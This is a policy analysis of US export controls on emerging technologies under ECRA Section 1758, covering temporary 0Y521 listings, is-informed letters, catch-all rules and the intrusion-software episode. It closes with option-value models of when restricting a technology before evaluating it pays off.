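| 2025 to November 2026 | 0 | None |

The total overstates how productive the search was, since 24 of the 47 entries are chemicals from a single rule. Rafaelof noted that the June 2020 additions, which included those chemicals, didn't seem to come directly from any of the fourteen categories. The additions came from continuing talks in the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

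Of the 47 controls, 46 went through either the Australia Group or Wassenaar. The United States imposed the other alone, on software for training a neural network to analyse geospatial images. This was the only control aimed specifically at AI software. The United States failed to win agreement on it at Wassenaar, and it expired in January 2023.

BIS sometimes used Section 1758 to speed up controls that the regimes had already agreed on. In August 2022, it brought controls on four Wassenaar items into force ahead of the others because they met the Section 1758 criteria (BIS 2022). Even so, this was about eight months after Wassenaar members agreed on them, close to the average delay of 8.5 months that Evans reported in 2019.

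In August 2026 the government published a new list of critical and emerging technologies as part of a national science and technology strategy. Like the 2018 notice, the list has fourteen broad areas, including biotechnology, hypersonics and AI, now called "super intelligence". The strategy identifies fields that matter, or may come to matter, to national security, but officials still have to determine which items within them warrant controls.

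### Delay, and the end of a distinction

Rafaelof wrote in June 2021 that the Commerce Department had so far failed to carry out its responsibilities. The Commission did not necessarily endorse that view, but its staff also had reason to worry about foreign investment. When a foreign investor wants a stake in an American company that works on an identified technology, the parties may have to notify CFIUS. Without a complete list of these technologies, CFIUS had less help in finding risky deals among the many it could review. Foreign investors had put just over $17 billion into American AI startups in 2019 and 2020.

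Without a list of essential technologies from BIS, screening was harder, but CFIUS could still act on its own judgement. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not settled which robotics technologies were essential.

Gene editing illustrates the delay in export controls. BIS named genetic engineering in its 2018 notice, proposed a control on related software in November 2020 and imposed it in October 2021. Exports of the software could continue until then. The bureau may have lacked the staff to work faster, since it asked Congress in its 2021 budget for five more positions to help identify technologies.

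In May 2022 BIS blamed part of the delay on having to classify technologies as either emerging or foundational. BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins, used them as an example. The toxins occur naturally, so officials could call them foundational, but new methods of making and purifying them could count as emerging. A technology may also be in production at one company and still in development at another. BIS decided to drop the distinction and call all such items "Section 1758 technologies".

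Representative Michael McCaul objected that foundational technologies would escape control if BIS stopped looking for them separately from emerging ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction*, lawmakers had dropped a plan to let CFIUS review American companies' joint ventures abroad in exchange for requiring the Commerce Department to identify and control both kinds of technology.

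The toxins themselves were controlled quickly. BIS said in May 2022 that it would propose them to the Australia Group that July, and BIS's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) added them to the control list in January. Officials could reuse earlier findings about the danger because gonyautoxins belong to a family that includes an already controlled toxin, and nodularins closely resemble another controlled group. They could then concentrate on the change in ease of production.

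### What broad controls might have cost

Ezell and Foote estimated in 2019 what American firms might lose if BIS controlled the technologies in its 2018 notice too broadly. They chose twelve industries that use or develop such technologies, from pharmaceuticals to software. These industries exported about $49 billion a year to countries under an arms embargo, nearly all of it to China. They assumed that controls would eliminate 5%, 10% or 20% of these sales, and used growth between 2013 and 2018 to project the losses over the next five years.

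Ezell and Foote estimated that firms would lose between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion over five years, with between 18,000 and 74,000 jobs at risk. The upper estimate is about four times the lower one because it assumes 20% rather than 5%. They had no list of controls from which to calculate a likely percentage, so the range covers three scenarios and is not a forecast.

The method is also crude in ways that could inflate the result. Aerospace made up 38% of the projected losses, but that figure covers the whole industry, whereas the notice's most obvious aerospace category was hypersonics. The method also treats controlled products as lost sales, although a licence requirement doesn't always prevent an export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later complained of "overwhelming approval rates" for dual-use exports to China.

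The controls BIS adopted under Section 1758 covered much less than entire industries. Evidence from broader controls on chips is mixed. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading companies and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation so far. But *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), another ITIF report, estimated that American firms could lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year if semiconductor trade with China ended completely. Like the 2019 estimate, that figure is for a hypothetical policy.

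Both ITIF estimates support careful drafting, since a control on an entire category would cost far more than one on a few dangerous items. They don't show whether waiting was worthwhile, because they exclude the value of any security an earlier control might have provided.

### Why the list is so short

McCaul's House Foreign Affairs Committee saw the short list as a failure to act. In a 2024 report, it accused BIS of responding only after a crisis, noting that the bureau controlled advanced chips and supercomputers after the discovery that American technology had helped China develop hypersonic weapons. Former officials also blamed the bureau's place in a department that promotes exports. The committee wanted BIS to restrict technologies that "may appear benign today" but could later threaten security.

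That would largely abandon the principle of evaluating first. The committee's own evidence also casts doubt on how much such controls would achieve. It reported that China was leading in 37 of 44 critical technologies, and an American restriction would deny China little in any technology where it really does lead.

Hirschhorn had offered a different explanation about a year and a half after ECRA passed. He suggested that Congress had asked for something close to a "null set", an empty category, because emerging technologies are often too undefined to control and foundational ones are usually too widely available for American controls to make much difference. Officials already watched new technologies and restricted them once a military use became concrete, preferably with allies. He therefore doubted that Section 1758 would lead to controls much different from those the existing system would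 have produced.

That prediction has largely held, since every lasting control on BIS's list went through an existing regime. But this doesn't prove that officials were right to leave everything else out. The list contains only technologies they decided to control, so an outsider can't tell whether they examined brain-computer interfaces, another of the 2018 categories, and rejected them, or never completed an evaluation.

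Some technologies outside the list turned out to warrant controls. In September 2024 BIS restricted certain quantum computing, semiconductor and 3D printing items (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items*, 2024). The Wassenaar members had not agreed on these controls, but several partner countries had adopted similar ones. BIS imposed the controls immediately on national security grounds. It cited Section 1758 in promising to seek wider agreement, but the controls don't appear on its Section 1758 list.

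So the short list partly reflects how BIS counts, but it also reflects delay, at least for quantum computing, which BIS named as a candidate in November 2018. In 2023, researchers could still reasonably argue that nobody had identified a security risk clear enough to justify restricting it. BIS concluded otherwise in 2024, nearly six years after it began asking.

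## Control before evaluation: temporary, interim and use-based restrictions

A government can restrict a technology before evaluating it and study it while the restriction is in force. If the technology proves harmless, officials lift the restriction, and exporters have lost some sales. If it proves dangerous, rivals have had less time to get hold of it. American law offers three ways of doing this, which differ in what officials must know beforehand.

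- A temporary classification puts an item on the control list for a limited time. Officials must be able to describe the item, but a preliminary view of its military value is enough.
- An interim control by private letter binds one company. Officials must know who has the technology and which transfers they want to stop. The statute leaves room for argument about what else they must have found.
- A catch-all control applies to a use or a buyer. Officials need no view of the item, but they must already have decided which uses are unacceptable.

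### A temporary place on the list

BIS created the 0Y521 series in 2012 for items that seem to warrant control but match no existing entry on the Commerce Control List. The law firm Akin Gump's alert *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) explains the name. The Y stands for the item's group among the list's five, the 5 marks a control that the United States imposes alone, and the 21 corresponds to a similar category on the State Department's munitions list. Software in the series is therefore 0D521.

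Candidates for 0Y521 usually come from exporters. A company may ask the government for a formal ruling on its product's classification. If officials decide that the product is new and sensitive and that neither the munitions list nor the Commerce Control List adequately covers it, they can use 0Y521 as a placeholder while they work out a proper entry.

The Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item. The regulation requires them to determine that the item provides "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage" to the United States, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. BIS has paraphrased the first requirement more loosely, saying that the item "may provide" such an advantage. Both versions are easier to satisfy than Section 1758's standard, "essential to the national security", and the looser one comes close to requiring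 only a potential advantage.

Under the resulting control, exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception is for the US government's own use. But the classification expires after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can renew it twice, for a year each time, and only if the United States has proposed a matching control to the relevant international regime (BIS, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). BIS can extend it beyond three years only if the head of BIS determines that doing so is in the interest of national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish every extension. If BIS neither renews the classification nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item falls into EAR99.

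### Finding objects in satellite images

On 6 January 2020 BIS used the series to restrict software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and point clouds, which are sets of data points that map a surface. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered only software that did all of the following:

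1. gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples;
2. reduced the variation between the positive samples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation;
3. trained a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to detect the object from those samples;
4. used the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

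An analyst could use such a program to mark some trucks in satellite photographs, have it align the samples and train a network on them, and then search new photographs for more trucks. The military value is easy to see, although BIS did not explain the national security concern behind the rule.

The control took effect on the day BIS published it, and the public then had two months to comment. It covered the software but not the technical knowledge needed to write it. Under the deemed export rule, however, an American company needed a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee on a work visa, unless the employee was Canadian. According to Akin Gump, this applied even if the employee had created the software.

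In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, objected that the rule contained no numbers. He contrasted it with a rule that allows exports of chips made at 15 nanometres and forbids those made at 7, which leaves exporters nothing to interpret. He also thought only the fourth feature was distinctive, since nearly any machine-learning project has an interface, cleans up its data and trains a network on examples. The same code could analyse medical scans or game graphics without falling under the rule, and public projects were already close to doing what the rule described.

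The rule had no numerical thresholds, so its scope depended on its wording, and BIS had left many terms undefined. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the optics society SPIE, listed "geospatial imagery" and "rotational pattern" among the undefined terms. Akin Gump asked whether "geospatial imagery" could include data from a car's laser sensors, rooftop security cameras or a panoramic video on a phone. If "rotational pattern" meant recognising the same object from different angles, many ordinary image-recognition programs would qualify.

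The rule was also easy to avoid. It covered only software with all four features, so a program that did the same job without a graphical interface fell outside it. BIS may have written such a detailed description to avoid controlling the whole field of image recognition. But a detailed description of one product is a poor substitute for a performance threshold, because competitors can match the performance with a different design.

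BIS renewed the control twice, both times because of delays at Wassenaar. The United States had submitted its proposal within the first year, but the members did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for it. In its notice of the second renewal, BIS did not report what the software had turned out to do, who had tried to buy it or whether foreign firms sold an equivalent.

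The United States never won agreement at Wassenaar. The control expired on 6 January 2023, returning the software to EAR99 without any public finding that it was harmless. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the entry with that expiry date, and its last amendment is the renewal of January 2022. The control on the only other item in the table, an epoxy that hides critical components from X-ray imaging, expired in November 2016.

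The episode partly rebuts the argument against controlling a technology before evaluating it. BIS imposed a restriction quickly, based on a modest finding, and the restriction ended on schedule. But officials still had to describe the item precisely, which is one of the hardest things to do with a young technology. There is also little public sign that they used the three years to learn more about the technology.

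### Private letters and Section 1758

BIS can act faster still by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed that BIS had told it to get a licence before sending two of its most advanced chips to China or Russia. BIS published general rules on advanced chips that October.

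A letter is most useful in a case like the chips, where officials knew roughly what the chips could do and who wanted them, and the letter stopped sales for the weeks they needed to finish a regulation. A letter about a technology that officials don't yet understand has to last until they do, which may take much longer.

Section 1758(b)(1) orders the Commerce Department to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", including through interim controls such as informing a person that they need a licence. Subsection (a) contains the interagency process for deciding which technologies are essential to national security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited (b)(1) in its letter restricting two Anthropic models. That was the first use of the power, according to an export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*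 (2026), so there was little past practice to show what it requires.

On the stricter reading, the department may impose controls, including interim ones, only on technology already identified through the interagency process in subsection (a). An interim control would then prevent exports during the months between identification and the regulation. According to the U.S. Code, the interagency process must also "include a notice and comment period", so the public would hear about a technology before any company received a letter about it.

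The looser reading allows a letter before the full process is complete. The best argument for it is that if officials must first announce that they are considering a technology, its owner can export it during the comment period, and foreign buyers have a reason to hurry. This would defeat much of the purpose of a private letter. The wording also does not clearly rule this reading out, because it requires the process to include a comment period but does not state that the period must come before an interim control. A moderate version of this reading would require the departments to agree that a technology is essential before sending the letter, but let them consult the public afterward.

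BIS's conduct supports both readings. Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose the 0Y521 series for the geospatial software because Section 1758 would have required a proposed rule and public comments first. That would suggest that officials accepted the stricter reading in 2020. But BIS later described the control as consistent with Section 1758 and now counts it among its Section 1758 controls, even though it restricted the software before taking comments.

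ECRA generally exempts export control rules from the notice requirements that apply to most federal regulations, and BIS relied on that exemption in 2020. But Section 1758 has its own notice requirement, which Congress is unlikely to have added if it wanted the general exemption to apply to the technologies that section covers.

The stricter reading fits the text better, since every control in (b)(1), interim or not, applies to identified technology. It is inconvenient in practice, but Congress could have accepted a delay in return for some protection against hasty controls. If the stricter reading is right, Section 1758 only lets the department act quickly once the evaluation is done, and doesn't authorise any control before then.

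Six days after the June letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They cited subsection (b)(2)(B) for that process, but the notice requirement is in (a)(2)(C). Subsection (b)(2)(B) covers the countries, uses and users the department must consider when it sets the level of control.

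The mistake matters to the legal argument because the correct citation makes the lawmakers' question more pointed. The notice requirement is in (a), so it is part of identifying a technology, and the power to issue an interim control depends on that identification. If the requirement were in (b), it would govern how strictly the department controls a technology it has already identified.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said BIS doesn't necessarily consult other departments on is-informed letters as it does on licence applications. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, most of which rest on catch-all rules. But it is hard to reconcile with Section 1758, under which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all take part in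 identification.

### Controlling the use instead of the item

Catch-all controls avoid the problem of identification. Weinstein and Wolf argued for applying them to AI in a 2023 article for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They argued that existing rules already covered some of the most feared uses of AI. Anyone, American or foreign, needs a licence to export American software or technology if they know it will help make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

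Under the rules, an exporter counts as knowing that a buyer is making missiles if it is aware of a high probability of this or deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter who notices something suspicious must resolve the suspicion before going ahead. If the exporter suspects nothing but BIS does, BIS can inform the exporter, orally or in writing, that the transaction needs a licence. Weinstein and Wolf imagined a foreign company planning to pass an American AI model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile. BIS could require a licence for that transfer even if the model were not on any control list, and would probably deny the licence.

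Other rules restrict what Americans do, whatever tools they use. An American may not help anyone develop a biological weapon, even with a foreign or freely published AI model. Because such rules apply to people, they partly avoid the problem that nobody can recall freely published software. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS the power to restrict American support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. The earlier law had mentioned only military intelligence. Weinstein and Wolf suggested using this power if officials couldn't define clear technical thresholds for dangerous AI systems.

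They also note that a catch-all control doesn't cover someone who neither knows of a dangerous use nor has been told of one by BIS. It also doesn't cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology that is outside American jurisdiction, or activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreigner.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has similar rules. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authorities tell it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The regulation also has a catch-all for cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

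Use-based restrictions work best where governments have already agreed which uses are unacceptable. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI wrote in 2026 that existing controls cover AI models, algorithms and training data destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that treaties give clear guidance on refusing licences for them. But after years of discussion, governments have not specified which uses of AI in conventional warfare or policing are dangerous enough to need especially strict control. Brockmann proposed that they name some, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

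So a catch-all control also depends on an evaluation of how a technology is used. Governments completed that evaluation for nerve gas long ago, but they have not completed it for software that helps an army choose targets, and a catch-all control still requires them to.

A more common objection is that these controls depend on what the exporter knows. Brockmann pointed out that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. When the export is a file, officials can see little of what passes between a company and its customers, and they may need digital forensics to prove a violation. The power to inform exporters helps only if the government has learned about the buyer from another source.

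Officials can be tempted to stretch a use-based power until it works like a ban on the item. The June 2026 letter relied on Section 1758 and on a catch-all rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the use of the catch-all rule odd, because the letter restricted access for all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. A catch-all control can work without an evaluation of the item because it is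 narrow. If it applies to everyone, it becomes a control on the item, and officials again have to determine whether the item is dangerous enough to justify it.

### Intrusion software: learning the costs too late

Restricting a technology early can also do harm that officials didn't anticipate. The best-known example is the control on intrusion software, which Wassenaar members adopted in December 2013. Governments had a fairly clear target in the companies that sold hacking and surveillance tools to repressive regimes, but they didn't clearly understand who else used the same techniques.

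The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences to extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled so that people whose machines were infected wouldn't become illegal exporters.

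Controlling intrusion software was a problem because security researchers develop it too. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it, then explains the program to the engineers who must fix the flaw. If those engineers are in another country, the explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. Companies use similar products to test their own networks by attacking them, and their foreign employees' access to these products could count as a deemed export.

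In May 2015 BIS proposed to put the entry into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS also planned to refuse licences by default for products that could use previously unknown flaws or hide an intruder's presence. It received nearly 300 comments, many of them from security companies and researchers who feared that they would have to wait for a licence while attackers carried on without one. A delay of even a few days can make a defender's response to an attack too late to help.

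BIS withdrew the proposal but could not change the control text alone because the United States had agreed to it with forty other governments. The European Union had added the original entry to its control list at the end of 2014. In 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the control to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. BIS published its own rule in October 2021, with a licence exception for much legitimate security work. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

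The public consultation exposed problems that the negotiators had missed and kept the broad version out of American law. But BIS consulted the people affected only after the text had become an international commitment, which was too late to prevent those problems. Because an ordinary Wassenaar entry has no expiry date, correcting the text required every member to agree.

If officials restrict a technology that didn't need it, a temporary control does less harm than a permanent one, but only to exporters who can wait. A maker of satellite-imaging software may lose a contract during a one-year restriction, while a researcher who can't send a warning about a flaw for a year loses the chance to prevent an attack. Officials therefore need to know whether even a short restriction would stop people from defending themselves before they impose it. They can often find out by asking a few of those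 people in confidence.

### What keeps a temporary control temporary

A control under the 0Y521 series expires unless officials publicly renew it, whereas an is-informed letter with no end date stays in force if they do nothing. Officials may find it safer to leave such a letter in place, because they would be blamed for a dangerous export, while the company loses the sales.

Section 1758 sets no time limit for interim controls. Its only deadline is a three-year review of any control that an international regime hasn't adopted. The three years start when the Secretary of State proposes the technology to the regime, and the duty to propose applies to identified technologies. If the department can issue a letter before identification, as the looser reading allows, the three years may never start, which would remove the main pressure to end the control.

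Secrecy makes review harder. The Commerce Department must report to several congressional committees at least every 180 days on what it has done under Section 1758, including any interim controls. But competitors, customers and outside experts can't comment on a letter they haven't seen, even though they might know that a technology is available elsewhere or that a control is doing harm. By contrast, anyone could read the rule on geospatial software and send BIS evidence about foreign equivalents.

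A company under a control also needs to know what would end it. In June 2026, the four House members asked the Commerce Department what criteria and timeline it would use to withdraw the licence requirement, and who would decide. In August, five senators wrote to the administration asking for criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions on AI models, and for a way to present technical evidence and appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). Without such criteria, a company can't tell whether to fix something, supply more evidence or wait.

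One remedy is to use the instruments in sequence. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could follow its letter with a published 0Y521 entry once it had identified the relevant technical parameters. The letter would stop exports in an emergency, and the entry would then give every developer the same rule, with an expiry date. This would work only if officials had to replace the letter with the entry within a fixed period. Otherwise, the letter could remain in force while they looked for parameters.

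Even the 0Y521 series has weaknesses. The head of BIS can extend a control beyond three years by finding that an extension is in the national interest, and the published procedure sets no final limit. More importantly, the conditions for renewal concern diplomacy. BIS could keep controlling the geospatial software for a second and third year because it had sent a proposal to Wassenaar, whether or not it had learned anything about the software. A better condition would require officials to publish, or at least give to Congress, what they had learned since the last renewal about the technology's uses, its foreign suppliers and the cost of the control. A restriction could then last beyond its first year only if the evaluation it was meant to allow time for had begun.

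## When it pays to restrict first: a model of irreversible release

If a government restricts a technology before evaluating it, it can still release the technology later if it proves harmless, but if it releases a dangerous technology first, it often can't recall it. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, initially to decide when to build on wild land, and their work helps show when this difference justifies restricting first.

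### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) sets out the basic idea, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose a landowner can develop a forest now or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how valuable the standing forest is, but the owner will find out before the second decision.

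The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of this. If the forest turns out to be valuable, an owner who has waited gets 320 by preserving it and 140 by developing it. If it turns out to be ordinary, the owner gets 60 by preserving it and still gets 140 by developing it. An owner who waits and learns which is true can therefore get 320 in one case and 140 in the other, or 230 on average at even odds. If the owner waits but learns nothing, the best choice is to preserve the forest, which is worth 190 on average. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, often just called option value. For an owner who leaves the forest alone at first, it is the expected value of deciding later with the information, minus the best expected value of deciding without it. The owner must still compare waiting with developing at once. In the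 OECD's example, developing at once is worth more than committing to preserve the forest but less than waiting.

Cost-benefit analysts often left out option value by replacing an uncertain benefit with its average. Fisher admits doing the same in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). Option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it is never negative. But it exists only if the decision maker expects to learn something and can still act on it.

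A positive option value favors waiting, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that it must be weighed against the cost of delay, which may be larger. They also distinguished learning that can happen while we wait from learning that requires acting. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a field holds commercial quantities. If only the risky step yields the information, the case for taking at least a small step becomes stronger.

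### Adopting a technology while learning about its harms

Economists who study AI have since disagreed about which kind of learning applies. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some industries could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows.

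In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because they assume that the damage from misuse grows with the technology's capabilities. When the potential damage is small, faster progress calls for faster adoption. These adoption times depend on assumed numbers, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

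In the model, companies also adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Exporters are usually in this position, since a rival army's gains don't appear in their accounts. One remedy is to keep the new technology out of just the most dangerous industries until the risk looks small. A use-based export control works similarly.

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that society learns at the same rate however widely people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through real use. Let b be the benefit of adoption in each of two periods, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight that a planner puts on the second period. If use reveals any harm and the planner can then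 withdraw the technology, adopting it fully at once pays when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm were below 25%. A planner who learns from use should adopt it at any chance up to about 39%, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out. (The draft's simplified version of this condition has a sign error, which would put the limit at 61%.)

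The results change when adoption is permanent. The table shows how first-period adoption differs between a planner who expects to learn and one who expects to learn nothing. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
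| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

In both models, an optimist should slow down when adoption is permanent and tests can reveal the harm. The models differ mostly in what tests can reveal. Gans thinks laboratory evaluation works well for drugs and building materials, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans proposed small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

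Export controls partly avoid this disagreement because they leave most domestic use alone. A government can learn from its own citizens' use of a technology while withholding it from rivals. Domestic use can show what the technology does and how criminals misuse it, but it shows much less about what a foreign army would do with it. A government that exports the technology to find out may learn only after the harm is done, or not at all if the army hides how it uses the technology.

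In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combined both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. They proved that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by setting an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up its technology in each period, and revising it as evidence arrives. An export licensing office could do something similar by approving a few customers first and more later, but it would need to be able to observe the scale of use and keep up with the evidence.

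### A worked example

The following model is an illustration of the export decision, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. It has five quantities:

- p, the chance that the item is dangerous, is 0.05;
- H, the harm if rivals get a dangerous item, is 1,000;
- C, the benefit lost while officials evaluate the item, is 10;
- B, the later benefit of having released it, is 100;
- q, the chance that rivals get an equivalent anyway, starts at 0.

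Suppose for now that the evaluation is always right and that release is permanent. Officials who restrict first will evaluate an item, then release it if it is safe and keep it restricted if it is dangerous.

| Decision | Item is safe (95%) | Item is dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release at once | 110 | −890 | 60 |
| Restrict, evaluate, then decide | 100 | 0 | 95 |

On present evidence, releasing the item looks like a good bet, with benefits of 110 against an expected harm of 50. Restricting first is better still, because officials give up 10 for the chance to avoid the one case in twenty that ends badly. In general, restricting first is better when

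p[(1 − q)H − B] > C.

The term in brackets is the net gain from discovering a danger, which is the harm officials can still prevent minus the later benefit they give up by withholding the item. With these numbers, the left side is 45, which is the quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. It is well above C, the loss from waiting, which is 10.

Restricting first is the better choice here whenever the chance that the item is dangerous is above about 1.1%. Officials can therefore restrict an item before finding that it is dangerous, provided they have a credible reason to think it might be and an evaluation that can determine whether it is.

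They also need the restriction to keep the item from rivals. If q rises to 0.8, above the break-even point of 0.7, the left side falls to 5 and officials should release the item at once. A more thorough evaluation wouldn't help, since the evaluation is already perfect, so officials would have to look at what foreign suppliers can offer.

The chance of a foreign equivalent also grows with time and differs between groups. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of an AI model that both attackers and defenders can use. Its baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, by theft, independent development or another route, and that ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. On those assumptions, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year and 85% after two. In the example above, a q of 61% would favour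 restricting and a q of 85% would favour releasing.

After that first year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so the restriction would be holding back a larger share of the people it was meant to protect. Commey doesn't conclude that release is always better in such cases, because releasing the technology also helps opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get it.

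Officials can sometimes release an item to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers who exploit software flaws and defenders who patch them. Defenders have more to do, since they must test a patch and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model at the same time didn't help the defenders in this race, but giving it to them early did. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the capability estimates came from a panel of language models standing in for experts. The paper also reports a real case, in which Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. An export control that gave defenders a similar head start would have to license foreign defenders too, and defenders would have to finish their patches before attackers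 found a substitute for the model.

### When the evaluation makes mistakes

Real evaluations miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Let s be the chance that the evaluation detects a dangerous item, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one. Officials release whatever passes. Restricting first is now better when

p·s[(1 − q)H − B] > C + (1 − p)·f·B.

The left side is smaller because officials prevent only the harm they detect, and the right side is larger because they also hold back some safe items. With s = 0.6, f = 0.1 and q = 0, the left side is 27 and the right side is 19.5. Restricting first is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 35 to 7.5.

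Small changes can now reverse the answer. If the evaluation took twice as long and C rose to 20, the right side would be 29.5 and releasing at once would be better. Releasing at once is also better if the false alarm rate exceeds about 18%, or if rivals have more than a 25% chance of getting an equivalent. That last threshold was 70% with a perfect evaluation, so foreign supply matters much more when the evaluation is weak.

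Officials can't improve the outcome just by being more cautious, because if they flag every doubtful item, they detect more dangers but also raise more false alarms. If they learn nothing during the restriction, they detect no dangers, so the left side is zero and the delay is a pure loss. BIS may have come close to this when it controlled geospatial imaging software for three years with little public sign that it had learned more about it. If officials will learn nothing, restricting makes sense only if the item already looks too dangerous to release. With these numbers it doesn't, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

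### When release can be undone

Some releases are not permanent. A company that runs software on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer, though it can't do the same with copies that the customer has downloaded. Suppose officials allow supervised use while they evaluate an item, and end it if they find a danger. Let h be the share of the harm that occurs before they cut off access. With a perfect evaluation and no foreign equivalent, restricting first is better only when

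p·h·H > C.

The later benefit B drops out because officials eventually make the same decision about the item either way. The choice therefore depends on whether the harm done during the evaluation exceeds the benefit of use during it. At h = 0.1 the harm is 5 and the benefit is 10, so supervised release is better. Its average value is 100, compared with 95 for restricting first and 60 for permanent release.

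This result depends on how quickly harm occurs. Supervised release loses its advantage once h exceeds 0.2. If H were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the left side would be 50 even at h = 0.1, and restricting first would be far better. Officials also have to count what a customer keeps after losing access, such as a stolen design or a rival AI model trained on the original's outputs.

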